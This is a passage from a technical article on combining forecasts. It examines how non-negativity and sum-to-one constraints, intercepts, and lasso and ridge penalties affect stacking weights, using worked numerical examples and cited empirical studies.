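This adjustment would make the original entries wrong if they were exact, but a forecaster has to estimate them. A forecast usually gets a negative weight because its estimated covariances are high. The highest estimates are the most likely to be too high by chance, so lowering them tends to correct errors. Jagannathan and Ma found that the constraint reduced the risk of portfolios even when the true best weights included negative ones. With the constraint, the ordinary covariance matrix of monthly returns also did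 as well as more elaborate estimates. But their evidence comes from large portfolios of shares, and a forecaster with four base models has far fewer covariances to estimate than an investor with hundreds of shares.

### How the constraints compare in theory

Zou and colleagues compare how different constraints on the weights affect the combined forecast. They consider weights with no restriction, weights that sum to one, weights between zero and one, and weights that meet both conditions. They also consider weights whose squares sum to one, a rule from a method that computes the weights as an eigenvector.

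A stricter constraint can never improve the fit to the past data, because it only removes possible weights. To analyze the bias, Zou and colleagues assume that some fixed set of weights gives the expected outcome exactly. Unconstrained weights then have no bias, each of the two constraints can introduce some, and both together can introduce the most. This ranking treats the average of the constrained estimates as approximately equal to the allowed weights closest to the true ones. In the running example, the true weight on B is −0.19, so the bias comes from moving it to zero.

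The ranking for the variance is the reverse. Zou and colleagues prove upper limits on the variance that comes from estimating the weights. With weights between zero and one, the limit is the number of forecasts times the sum of the squared forecasts. If the weights must also sum to one, the limit is the sum of the squared forecasts. There is no such limit for free weights or for weights that only have to sum to one. These limits are very loose. For three forecasts of about 100, they are 90,000 and 30,000, whereas the actual variance from estimating free weights on 20 periods is about 0.4. They show that non-negative weights rule out unlimited errors, but not how much the constraint helps with typical data.

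Zou and colleagues also show that, with or without the sum-to-one and non-negativity constraints, the weights are unique if no base forecast is an exact weighted sum of the others over the validation window. That condition requires at least as many periods as forecasts. If two models always give the same forecast, the reported weights depend on the software's algorithm. Zou and colleagues add that the rule on squared weights usually gives many forecasts some weight, whereas non-negative weights that sum to one tend to be sparse, meaning that many are zero.

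### Keeping some negative weights

Radchenko and colleagues agree that limiting negative weights usually helps, but they argue that zero is an arbitrary limit. They suggest a limit below zero, such as −0.3, which the forecaster can choose by testing several values on past data.

They show the effect with a simulated series in which each value is −0.5 times the previous one plus random noise, so high values tend to follow low ones. One forecast repeats the latest value, so it is usually on the wrong side of the average. The other is a quarter of the value one period earlier. The best weight on the first forecast is −0.29. With 30 observations, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.11, so the true weight is more than two standard errors below zero. By the rule of 0.84 standard errors, the constraint should do harm. With a lower limit of zero, the first forecast almost always gets no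 weight, and the combination is little better than the second forecast alone, which has a mean squared error of 1.25. With the best limit, −0.26, the mean squared error is 1.12, close to the 1.11 of the true best weights.

The simulation favours negative weights because the two forecasts are deliberately poor and the series never changes its behaviour. When Radchenko and colleagues varied the coefficient from its original value of −0.5, a lower limit of zero on the weights did worse than no limit for coefficients from −0.2 to −0.8, but better at −0.1 and −0.9.

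The test on real data uses the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, in which about 100 economists forecast inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. Since most of them use the same information, they are often all wrong in the same direction. Actual growth was outside the range of all the one-year forecasts in 83% of periods, and unemployment in 37%. In those periods, no combination with non-negative weights that sum to one could have been exactly right.

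The table shows mean squared errors over the last 16 quarters of the data, up to mid-2018, divided by the mean squared error of the simple average. A value below one means a lower error than the simple average's. The weights sum to one in each case.

| | Inflation, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | Growth, 1 year | Growth, 2 years | Unemployment, 1 year | Unemployment, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
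| Free weights | 8.96 | 3.81 | 0.87 | 5.34 | 1.07 | 4.63 |
| Negative weights set to zero after fitting, the rest rescaled | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Non-negativity constraint in the fit | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Limited negative weights, with the limit chosen on past data | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

The free weights were extreme, ranging from −30 to 25 for growth two years ahead, and they gave worse forecasts than the simple average in five of the six cases. Most of the improvement came from the non-negativity constraint. Allowing some negative weights made almost no difference for inflation and a small difference for growth, but it lowered the relative error for unemployment one year ahead from 0.70 to 0.46. These results are weak evidence for a general rule because they cover 16 quarters and the forecast periods overlap. None of the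 gains over the simple average for inflation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The second and third rows of the table show that changing the weights after the fit differs from constraining the fit. If the forecaster sets a negative weight to zero afterwards, the other weights are still the ones estimated alongside it. The constrained fit estimates them again under the constraint. It did better in five of the six cases, the exception being unemployment two years ahead.

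A shared bias is another reason for negative weights. Suppose recent errors suggest that one forecast is now 3 too low and another 1 too low, and that the remaining errors each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. Even without correlation, the best weight on the first forecast is then −1/6. The forecaster could instead correct each forecast for its expected bias before combining them, which would remove the need for a negative weight.

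The last row of the table uses a cap on the gross weight, which is the sum of the absolute weights. Beck, Kozbur and Wolf (2023), in *Hedging Forecast Combinations With an Application to the Random Forest*, propose the same cap, which they take from portfolio selection. If the weights sum to one, a cap of 1 on the gross weight is the same as the non-negativity constraint. With a cap of 2, the negative weights can total no lower than −0.5 and the positive ones no higher than 1.5. The free weights in the running example have a gross weight of 1.37, so a cap of 1.5 would not change them. The weights from Clemen and Winkler's extreme case have a gross weight of 5.94, which a cap of 2 would reduce by about two thirds.

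Beck and colleagues tested the cap on random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They replaced the simple average of 500 trees with weights under a cap of 2, on 14 datasets and with training sets of 200 to 5,000 cases. This lowered the root mean squared error on 13 datasets, on two of them by more than 25% when the training set had 400 or more cases. It raised the error on the other dataset by at most 6%. Caps of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 gave similar results, all better than the non-negativity constraint. Removing the cap gave the worst results of the five settings, though they were still better on balance than those of the simple average.

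These datasets contain no time series. When Beck and colleagues tried their method on time series, it did not beat the simple average overall. They suggest that the error covariances are harder to estimate for time series, and that the process may change between the past data and the forecast period.

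## Why the intercept is left out and what then fixes the sum of the weights

An ordinary regression adds a constant, the intercept, to every prediction. Most stacking regressions leave it out, and many also do not require the weights to sum to one. The sum could then take almost any value, but for quantities such as sales or electricity demand it is usually very close to one.

### Granger and Ramanathan's three regressions

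*Improved methods of combining forecasts* (Granger and Ramanathan, 1984) compares three ways of regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. The methods differ in when the combined forecast is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero.

| Regression | Equation | When the combined forecast is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Free weights | yₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ fₜᵢ + error | Usually not, even with unbiased base forecasts, unless the weights happen to sum to one |
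| Weights that sum to one | yₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ fₜᵢ + error, with Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 | When every base forecast is unbiased |
| Free weights with an intercept | yₜ = b + Σᵢ wᵢ fₜᵢ + error | Also when base forecasts are biased, if the biases stay the same |

If the weights sum to one, the bias of the combination is the weighted average of the base forecasts' biases, so combining unbiased forecasts gives an unbiased forecast whatever the weights. The course notes *Combination of Forecasts* prove this for two forecasts, and use the intercept only when at least one forecast is biased.

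According to Wang and colleagues, Granger and Ramanathan argued that free weights with an intercept are better whether or not the base forecasts are biased. They tested the three regressions on forecasts of quarterly hog prices and recommended the one with the intercept.

An intercept can help even when there is no bias to correct. In the running example, suppose that the quantity varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 5 (a variance of 25). With an intercept, the best non-negative weights still split the total between A and C in the ratio 0.78 to 0.22, but they sum to only 0.875, and the intercept is 12.5. The mean squared error falls from 3.56 to 3.11. If the base forecasts average 106, some of the 6-point difference from 100 is probably error, because the outcome is usually closer to 100, so the regression moves the forecast to 105.3.

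This gain depends on the errors being uncorrelated with the outcome, as they are in the example. If the base models had already shrunk their forecasts towards the mean by the right amount, the intercept would bring no gain.

### Reasons to leave it out

The intercept of 12.5 is right only as long as the quantity stays around 100. If the quantity moves to 150 and all three base forecasts are still right on average, the combined forecast averages 0.875 × 150 + 12.5 = 143.8, which is 6.2 too low. The mean squared error rises from 3.11 to about 42. Without the intercept it stays at 3.56.

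If the level moves by d, a combination with an intercept and a total weight of s misses by (1 − s) × d. In the example, a move of 5.3, about one standard deviation of the outcome, is enough to cancel the gain from the intercept. Wang and colleagues cite De Menezes and co-authors (2000), who similarly advised checking that a series is stationary (its average and variability do not change over time) before using the regression with an intercept.

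Without an intercept, the combined forecast is a weighted sum of the base forecasts alone. If all the models forecast 150 and the weights sum to one, the combined forecast is 150. Leaving out the intercept matters even more when one regression covers many series. If the data are unscaled, a pooled intercept of 12.5 would add 12.5 units to the forecasts for both a product that sells 20 units a week and one that sells 20,000.

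The intercept is also one more number to estimate. With weights that sum to one and 20 past periods, adding an intercept raises the expected error variance in the running example from 3.84 to 4.06 if the base forecasts are unbiased. It improves the combined forecast on average only if the base forecasts share a bias of more than about 0.44.

Later tests mostly favoured the restrictions. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied to Granger and Ramanathan that restrictions can make the combined forecast more efficient, and found small gains from them for forecasts of US gross national product. Holden and Peel (1986), in *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, combined forecasts of growth and inflation in the UK. For the econometric forecasts, a restricted combination beat both the unrestricted one and the simple average.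 They argue that such forecasts can look biased in hindsight even though they were unbiased when made, in which case an intercept would correct for errors that arose by chance. *On the efficacy of constraints on the linear combination forecast model* combined analysts' forecasts of company earnings growth with those of a statistical model, and generally got the best results when the weights summed to one and there was no intercept.

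These studies generally compare a regression with both restrictions to one with neither, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from dropping the intercept.

### The cost when all the models share a bias

Suppose A, B and C are all 3 too high on average. Any weights that sum to one give a combination that is also 3 too high, which raises the mean squared error from 3.56 to 12.56. If the sum of the weights is unconstrained, the regression without an intercept lowers it to 0.971, because that scales the average forecast of 103 to about 100. The mean squared error then falls to about 3.4.

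If the models are always 3 units too high, rescaling corrects the bias only at the level where the forecaster fitted the weights. When the quantity moves to 150, the models' forecasts average 153 and the combination is 148.5, which is 1.5 too low. An intercept of −3 with weights that sum to one would be right at both levels. If the models are instead always 3% too high, rescaling works at any level, while subtracting 3 leaves the combination 1.5 too high at 150.

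The forecaster can also correct each base forecast for its average past error before the regression. But a correction of a fixed number of units is, like an intercept, a constant estimated from past data, so it has the same weakness when the bias changes.

### Splitting the error into a total and shares

Write each base forecast as the outcome plus an error, fₜᵢ = yₜ + eₜᵢ. The combined forecast is then

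Σᵢ wᵢ fₜᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢ yₜ + Σᵢ wᵢ eₜᵢ = s yₜ + Σᵢ wᵢ eₜᵢ

Subtracting the outcome gives the combined error:

combined error = (s − 1) yₜ + Σᵢ wᵢ eₜᵢ

This holds for any weights and any forecasts. The first term depends on the weights only through their sum, and it grows with the level of the series. The second is the weighted sum of the base errors, and the outcome does not appear in it separately.

Now write each weight as the total times a share, wᵢ = s × pᵢ, where the shares pᵢ sum to one. Let V be the error variance of the combination that uses the shares themselves as weights. If the base errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the outcome, the mean squared error is

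M (1 − s)² + s² V

where M is the mean square of the outcome. In the running example M is 10,000, while V is 3.56 for the best non-negative shares and 4.40 for equal shares. The table shows what happens when the total or the shares are wrong.

| Weights on A, B and C | Total | Error from the total | Error from the base forecasts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78, 0, 0.22 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
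| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| 0.76, 0, 0.22 | 0.98 | 4.00 | 3.41 | 7.41 |
| 0.74, 0, 0.21 | 0.95 | 25.00 | 3.21 | 28.21 |

Lowering the sum of the weights by 2% more than doubles the mean squared error, while moving more than a quarter of the weight from A to C raises the error by only a fifth.

For given shares, the total that minimises this expression is

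s = M / (M + V)

The best total of the weights is always below one, because a slightly smaller total also shrinks the base errors. In the example, any non-negative shares give a V between 3.56 and 9, so the best total is between 0.9991 and 0.9996. The least-squares weights therefore sum to nearly one without a constraint. Requiring them to sum to exactly one raises the lowest possible mean squared error by only about 0.001.

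The same arithmetic explains why the data determine the total much more precisely than the shares. Raising the total by 0.01 changes the combined forecast by about 1, because the forecasts are all near 100. Moving 0.01 of the weight from A to C changes it by only about 0.03, because those two forecasts typically differ by about 3. An error in the total therefore worsens the fit to the past data far more than an equal error in the shares, so the total has a much smaller standard error than the weight on A.

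The total stays close to one only because M is much larger than V. For a quantity that varies around zero with a variance of 25, such as a monthly percentage change, the same base errors give a best total of 25/(25 + 3.56) = 0.875. The regression with an intercept gives the same total, because the intercept removes the average level and leaves only the variation around it. Daily stock returns are much harder to forecast, so their best total could be close to zero.

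### When a sum-to-one rule is still worth having

If the weights already sum to nearly one, forcing them to sum to exactly one means the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the total. In the running example with free weights and 20 periods, this lowers the expected error variance by about 0.2, far more than the 0.001 that the constraint adds. The reduction shrinks as the history gets longer, but the increase does not, so the constraint lowers the expected error variance overall only for histories of up to roughly 2,900 periods.

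For a quantity that varies around zero with a variance of 25, the best sum of the weights is well below one, so requiring a sum of one reduces accuracy much more. Weights without this requirement then do better from about 12 periods on. *Nonnegativity Restricted Least Squares combinations* (1992) shows analytically that the gain from such constraints depends on the number of observations and the average level of the data used for the fit, which is consistent with these two cases.

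The calculation assumes that the base forecasts are unbiased. If they all have a bias of 3, the sum-to-one rule raises the mean squared error to 12.56, regardless of the length of the history.

### Serial correlation in the combined errors

Francis Diebold drew another conclusion from the decomposition in 1988. As Zou and colleagues explain, free weights can give a combined forecast whose errors are serially correlated, meaning that one period's error helps to predict the next, even if the errors of the base forecasts are not. The cause is the term (s − 1) yₜ, which adds a multiple of the outcome to the combined error unless the weights sum to one. Most economic series are serially correlated, and the term carries that correlation into the error.

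Serial correlation in the errors means that the combined forecast is wasting information, because a forecaster who can predict an error can also remove it. The amount wasted depends on the sum of the weights, s. In the running example without an intercept, (s − 1) yₜ stays near −0.04 in every period, so it does no harm. With an intercept and s = 0.875, this term accounts for 12% of the error variance. If the outcome's correlation with its previous value is 0.9, the combined error's correlation with its previous value is then 0.11.

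When a series has a trend, the error also drifts. If the weights sum to 0.98 and there is no intercept, the combined forecast goes from 2 too low to 4 too low as the series climbs from 100 to 200. According to Wang and colleagues, Diebold dealt with this by modelling the serial correlation in the combined errors, which improved the forecasts.

### A theorem for nested models

Breiman found that requiring the non-negative weights to sum to one made little difference to the results, so he left the requirement out. The weights still summed to roughly one in most of his experiments, and Chen and colleagues prove that this must happen in one setting.

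The models are nested least-squares regressions fitted to n observations of an outcome that equals an unknown function plus normal noise with known variance σ². Model k has dₖ parameters, and the analyst must choose the order of the variables without looking at the outcomes.

Their version of stacking chooses non-negative weights that minimise

mean squared error on the training data + (2τσ²/n) Σₖ wₖ dₖ

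where τ is a setting between 0 and 2. No model larger than the one that a criterion such as AIC selects can get any weight. The second term charges each weight in proportion to the size of its model. It takes the place of validation data and works like a lasso penalty that is heavier for larger models.

The guarantee that the stack beats the selected single model on average requires each model to have at least 4/(2 − τ) more parameters than the one before. With τ = 1, that means four more parameters. With a small τ, three are enough. If the gaps are at least 5/(2 − τ), the gain is at least

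C × (σ²/n) × d₁² τ(2 − τ) / (d₁ + nF/σ²)

where F is the mean square of the true function and d₁ is the size of the smallest model. C is a positive constant that does not depend on the data, but the theorem gives no value for it. The formula therefore says when the gain will be larger, but not how large it will be. For a given amount of noise and data, the guaranteed gain is smaller when the true pattern is stronger.

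The case of a single model shows why the total is below one. Let P be the mean square of the model's fitted values and d its number of parameters. In least squares, the average product of the outcome and the fitted values is also P. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is then P s² − 2P s + 2τσ² s d/n, which gives

s = 1 − τ (σ² d/n) / P

Here σ²d/n is the average squared noise in the fitted values, so the total falls short of one by τ times the share of the fit that is likely to be noise. With several models, the shortfall is the smallest of their individual shortfalls. For example, with τ = 1, 100 observations, a noise variance of 9 and three parameters, σ²d/n is 0.27. The total is then 0.99997 if P is 10,000, and 0.79 if P is 1.27, the expected value when the true pattern has a mean square of 1.

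In that second case, a total of one means using the model in full, which gives an expected squared error of 0.27. Multiplying its forecast by 0.79 would reduce the error to 0.21, if the analyst knew the right factor. Chen and colleagues report, from theory and experiments, that requiring a total of one can make the combination worse because it limits this shrinkage. The increase in error matters only when the pattern is weak compared with the noise. For a series around 100 with errors of 2 or 3, it is negligible.

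Their simulations used 1,000 observations and 50 nested regressions with 3, 6, and so on up to 150 variables. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, and the true function depended mainly on the first 35 or 60 variables. They repeated each experiment 3,000 times with signals of different strength. Stacking had a lower error than the model chosen by AIC in nearly all cases. With weak signals, it beat even the best single model, which only someone who knew the true function could have picked. It also beat two other methods of combining the models, both with non-negative weights that sum to one. But those methods differ from stacking in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sum of the weights.

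The simulations used τ = 1 and gaps of three parameters, although the theorem requires gaps of four when τ = 1. Chen and colleagues do not know whether their condition on the gaps is necessary, and these results suggest that it may be stricter than it needs to be.

### A model that keeps the intercept

In *Remote Sensing-Based Hybrid Statistical—Machine Learning Ensemble Modeling of Yellowfin Tuna Catch*, Wijepala, Niranjan and colleagues (2026) keep the intercept in their non-negative ridge regression. Their base models, three statistical regressions and two random forests, predict the monthly catch in five fishing grounds from satellite measurements of sea temperature and chlorophyll. They don't make the weights sum to one, reasoning that the intercept calibrates the combined prediction, so the weights don't have to correct its level.

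The fitted weights are 0.281, 0.214, 0.196, 0.167 and 0.116, which sum to 0.974. This sum makes sense only together with the intercept. Wijepala and colleagues work with the logarithm of the catch (plus one), which is about 13 for the median catch of about 431,000 kg. If every base forecast were 13 and there were no intercept, the combined forecast would be 12.66, which corresponds to a 29% lower catch.

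The usual objections to an intercept are weaker here. Because the model is fitted to logarithms, an intercept changes the forecasts for large and small fishing grounds by the same percentage. The weights also sum to nearly one, so the combined forecast depends little on the old catch level. If the catch and all the base models' forecasts halved, the combined forecast would be only about 2% too high.

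On past data not used to train the base models, the stack explained 17.7% of the variance of the logarithm of the catch, compared with 13.7% for the best single model. Its root mean squared error in kilograms was about 1% higher than the better random forest's. Wijepala and colleagues compare the stack only with its base models, so their results do not show whether the intercept helped.

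## What the lasso penalty does to non-negative weights

If no weight can be negative, the sum of the absolute weights is the total weight s, so the lasso penalty is λ × s. A unit of weight therefore adds the same penalty whether it goes to a good model or a bad one. This counts against the usual argument for the lasso in stacking, which Godahewa and colleagues also give, that it drops bad models.

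### When the weights must also sum to one

If the weights must also sum to one, the lasso penalty equals λ for every allowed set of weights. Adding a constant to the objective does not change which weights minimise it, so every value of λ gives the same weights, as *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging* (2026) proves.

Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012) point out in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* that requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one is a special case of the lasso. The lasso can be written with a cap on the sum of the absolute weights instead of a penalty. If weights sum to one, their absolute values sum to at least one, and to exactly one only if no weight is negative. The two constraints are therefore equivalent to a sum-to-one rule plus a lasso cap of one, the tightest cap that rule allows.

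The link comes from work on share portfolios. Brodie, Daubechies and colleagues (2007), in *Sparse and stable Markowitz portfolios*, show that when the weights sum to one but may be negative,

sum of absolute weights = 1 + 2 × (total size of the negative weights)

The lasso penalty then penalizes only negative weights. In the running example, B's weight rises from −0.19 to zero as λ increases to 0.31. At that point the weights are the same as under the non-negativity constraint, and increasing λ further does not change them.

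Conflitti and colleagues tested the two constraints on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. They combined the one-year-ahead forecasts of 63 economists, refitting the weights each quarter on the latest five years of data. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 63 weights from about 20 quarters. With the constraints, only two to five economists had a positive weight for inflation in any quarter, and one to six for growth. The mean squared error for inflation was 0.77, significantly lower than the simple average's 0.84. For growth it was 2.80, not significantly different from the simple average's 2.76.

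Because λ has no effect, the forecaster cannot use it to adjust how many economists get a weight. Conflitti and colleagues suggest allowing negative weights and then tuning λ. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020) combine probability forecasts in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, and they need both constraints because a negative weight could produce a negative probability. They therefore add a ridge penalty instead of a lasso penalty. Taylor and Wang (2025) also add a ridge penalty in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, where they combine up to 90 forecasts of large losses on share indices.

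Both of these penalties spread the weight more evenly. *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging* reverses the sign of the ridge penalty to select fewer models, which rewards unequal weights. In the running example, subtracting λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights from half the error variance removes C at λ = 2 and leaves only A. But A alone has an error variance of 4.00, compared with 3.56 for A and C together.

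### The solution when the total is free

Without the sum-to-one rule, the penalty does have an effect. As before, let M be the mean square of the outcome and V the error variance with the shares as weights. If the base errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the outcome, the objective is

½ [M (1 − s)² + s² V] + λ s

The shares affect only V. The best shares are the ones that make V smallest, whatever the values of s and λ, so the penalty does not change them. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the total:

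s = (M − λ) / (M + V)

The lasso penalty multiplies the unpenalised total weight by 1 − λ/M, and every weight shrinks by the same factor. In the running example, M is 10,000, the best shares are 7/9 on A and 2/9 on C, and V is 3.56.

| λ | Total | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9996 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.22 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.22 | 3.55 |
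| 100 | 0.9896 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.22 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.8997 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 103.5 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

With λ = 1,000, the combined forecast is about 90 when all the models forecast 100. The penalty raises the mean squared error by λ²/(M + V), which is negligible at λ = 1 but more than doubles the error at λ = 200.

The lasso penalty is of little use because it shrinks the sum of the weights, which the data already determine well, and leaves the uncertain split between the models unchanged.

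### Does the lasso drop bad models?

B's weight is zero in every row of the table, including the first, which has no penalty, so the zero comes from the non-negativity constraint. With a lasso penalty, the average product of a forecast and the remaining error, c, must at the optimum equal λ for every forecast with a positive weight and be at most λ for the others. For B, c is λ − 0.62 × s, which is below this threshold at every λ.

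B and C both have an error variance of 9, but C gets a weight and B doesn't because C's errors covary less with A's. If the covariance between the errors of A and B were 3 instead of 4.8, B would get 11% of the total weight. It would keep that share as λ increased, until all the weights reached zero together at λ = 10,000.

The lasso is known for selecting variables in ordinary regression, but it has its roots in stacking. In *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote*, Breiman (1995) multiplied each least-squares coefficient by a non-negative factor and capped the sum of the factors. As the cap gets tighter, more factors become zero. Breiman took the idea from earlier work on combining regressions with non-negative weights and a constraint on their sum. A preprint of the paper prompted Robert Tibshirani to devise the lasso.

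When the explanatory variables are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of one, the lasso subtracts λ from every positive coefficient, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.1, coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 0, so the weaker variable drops out. Forecasts of the same quantity are almost perfectly correlated, so the lasso instead shrinks their weights by about the same proportion. If λ is a tenth of the forecasts' mean square, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.81 and 0.09.

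### When the penalty does change the shares

Each model's share of the total weight stays fixed as λ grows if the average product of forecast and outcome is the same for every base model. This holds when all the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the outcome. Real forecasts meet this condition only roughly, so a large λ can remove models, and not necessarily the bad ones.

In the simplest case, the lasso drops the most accurate model because its forecasts are on a smaller scale. Suppose that this model, A, forecasts energy use per half-hour while B and C forecast it per hour, so A's numbers are half as large. A must then get twice the weight to make the same contribution, and the lasso penalizes that contribution twice as much. When λ is about 2.1, A drops out, B and C get about half the weight each, and the mean squared error rises from 3.55 to 5.50.

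Differences in scale are usually handled by standardising the inputs, which means dividing each by its standard deviation. Breiman calls this arbitrary, because dividing by another measure of spread would give a different regression. Standardising also changes the shares in stacking, because it penalises forecasts with larger standard deviations more heavily. If the outcome has a variance of 25, the forecasts of A have a standard deviation of 5.4 and those of C 5.8. With a penalty on the standardised weights, the lasso removes C, a less accurate model, at a λ of about 4.5, but the mean squared error rises to 4.06.

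Bias has a similar effect. If we combine only A and C, and C is 5 too high on average, the best weights are 0.75 on A and 0.24 on C, with a mean squared error of 3.47. Because C's forecasts are larger, C needs less weight to reach the level of the outcome, so moving weight from A to C lowers the penalty. With λ = 50, the weights are 0.46 and 0.51. With λ = 130, A's weight is zero, even though A is unbiased and has a mean squared error of 4, compared with 34 for C.

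An intercept removes the average level, so M becomes the variance of the outcome. This does not change the shares by itself, but the same λ and any differences between the forecasts have a much larger effect than in a regression without an intercept. With a variance of 25, the total weight is (25 − λ)/(25 + 3.56), which is 0.84 at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 25.

Model D's forecasts move only half as far from 100 as the outcome does, with an added error of variance 1 that is independent of A's error. The table shows the results of combining A and D.

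| | Weight on A | Weight on D | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept, λ = 0 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 1.85 |
| Intercept, λ = 3.03 | 0.76 | 0 | 3.76 |
| No intercept, λ = 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.58 |
| No intercept, λ = 3.03 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 2.58 |

With an intercept, a small lasso penalty sets D's weight to zero and doubles the error. D's forecasts vary little, so D needs a large weight, and the penalty increases with the size of the weight. Without an intercept, the same penalty makes almost no difference.

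A forecaster can also deliberately penalize some models more than others. For nested models, Chen and colleagues set a higher penalty on models with more parameters, which does change the models' shares of the total weight.

### Near-duplicate forecasts

If two base models always give the same forecast, the lasso penalty does not help to choose how to split the weight between them, because it depends only on the sum of their weights. A ridge penalty would make an equal split the best.

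When two forecasts are almost the same, chance often decides which one keeps a positive weight. For two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.95, the constrained fit on 20 past periods gives zero weight to one of them in a little under half of samples.

A small penalty does not help, and a large one makes the weights depend on chance in another way. If both errors have a variance of 4, the average errors of the two forecasts typically differ by about 0.14 over 20 periods. As in the example with the biased model, the penalty moves weight to the forecast that happened to be higher on average. At λ = 100, it moves about 0.35 of the total weight.

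In the survey of professional forecasters, Conflitti and colleagues found that the selected economists could change from one quarter to the next, a known drawback of the lasso when the inputs are highly correlated. Breiman had described the same problem for methods that pick a subset of variables, where removing one observation out of 100 could lead to a very different subset. Ridge regression was very stable by comparison, and the garrote was in between.

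### Computing the weights one at a time

Most software fits the lasso by coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. For forecast i, first compute what the other forecasts leave unexplained, the partial residual:

rₜ = yₜ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ fₜⱼ

Let b be the average of fₜᵢ × rₜ over the validation window, and a the average of fₜᵢ². As a function of wᵢ alone, the objective is ½ a wᵢ² − b wᵢ + λ wᵢ plus a constant. It is lowest at (b − λ)/a, or at zero if that number is negative, so the update is

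wᵢ = max(0, b − λ) / a

In the ordinary lasso, as described in *Learning Large Scale Sparse Models* (2023), a further case for negative weights adds λ to b when b is below −λ. The non-negativity constraint removes this case. *A Fast Coordinate Descent Method for High-Dimensional Non-Negative Least Squares* (2024) uses the fact that separate limits on each weight still allow an exact formula for each update. A sum-to-one constraint does not allow this, because changing a single weight would violate the constraint.

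The algorithm cycles through the forecasts until the weights stop changing, which can take very long when they all forecast the same quantity. In the running example with λ = 1 and all weights starting at zero, the first pass gives A a weight of 9,999/10,004 = 0.9995. B gets a weight of zero because its b − λ is −0.8. C has a b − λ of 2.0, which gives it a weight of only 0.0002. Each further pass closes about 0.09% of the remaining gap to the correct weights, so halving the gap takes about 770 passes.

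A program that stops once no weight changes by more than 0.001 would stop after the second pass, with nearly all the weight on A. If B came first in the data, the program would stop with nearly all the weight on B and a mean squared error of about 9. The forecaster might conclude that the lasso had selected a single model, even though the result depended only on the order of the columns. A stricter stopping rule avoids this, as does an algorithm that reaches the exact solution in a finite number of steps, such as Lawson and Hanson's for non-negative least squares.

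Stopping the optimization too early can also hide zeros. Brodie and colleagues suspect that earlier work on portfolios overlooked how many weights were zero because the programs stopped before those weights reached zero. They use a method that starts with a very large λ and follows the solution as λ falls. The weights change linearly with λ between a limited number of turning points, so the method only has to compute the solution at those points. Conflitti and colleagues use it for their forecasts, partly because it separates weights that are exactly zero from those that are just small.

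### Refitting the surviving models

A common remedy for the shrinkage is to use the lasso only to choose models, and then to refit those models without a penalty. In the running example, λ = 1,000 leaves A and C with a total weight of 0.90. Refitting them by non-negative least squares raises the total to 0.9996 and lowers the mean squared error from 103.5 to 3.55.

But these are the weights the forecaster would have got without the penalty. Refitting gives a different result only if the penalty has removed a model that non-negative least squares would have kept, and refitting cannot bring that model back. In the example where C is 5 too high, λ = 130 removes A. Refitting C alone gives it a weight of 0.95 and a mean squared error of 8.16, compared with 3.47 for the two models together.

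Selection is more useful when there are many forecasts and the weights can be negative, because λ can then control how many forecasts remain. Wang and colleagues describe Diebold and Shin's procedure, which uses the lasso to set some weights to zero and then shrinks the rest towards equality. In *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, Diebold and Shin (2018) applied this idea to the European Central Bank's survey and found, looking back at the outcomes, that the best solution was to discard most of the forecasters and average the rest. They therefore proposed choosing a subset to average directly, which needs no λ. These procedures beat the simple average and the median of all the forecasts, and did about as well as the forecaster who turned out best.

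Averaging the forecasts the lasso keeps avoids estimating their weights, but the choice of which forecasts to keep still depends on past data. In the running example, averaging A and C is better than averaging all three forecasts, but worse than using A alone.

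## What the ridge penalty does, and shrinking towards equal weights

Unlike the lasso penalty, the ridge penalty mainly changes how the total weight is split between the models. For forecasts of a large quantity, it barely changes the total until λ is very large.

### The penalty as extra error variance

Twice the ridge objective, again for errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with the outcome, is

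M (1 − s)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ σᵢⱼ + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

The double sum already contains each wᵢ² once, multiplied by the error variance σᵢᵢ. The penalty therefore has the same effect as adding λ to every error variance while leaving the covariances unchanged. The forecaster chooses the weights as if each base forecast also had independent noise of variance λ. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) adds the penalty directly to the double sum, with weights that sum to one.

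In the running example, λ = 1 raises the variances of A, B and C from 4, 9 and 9 to 5, 10 and 10, and lowers the correlation between the errors of A and B from 0.80 to 0.68. With λ = 10, the variances are 14, 19 and 19, and that correlation is 0.29. The models now look closer in accuracy and their errors look less correlated, and both changes favour spreading the weight.

They also remove the reason for a negative weight on B. Without the non-negativity constraint, the ratio of B's weight to A's is

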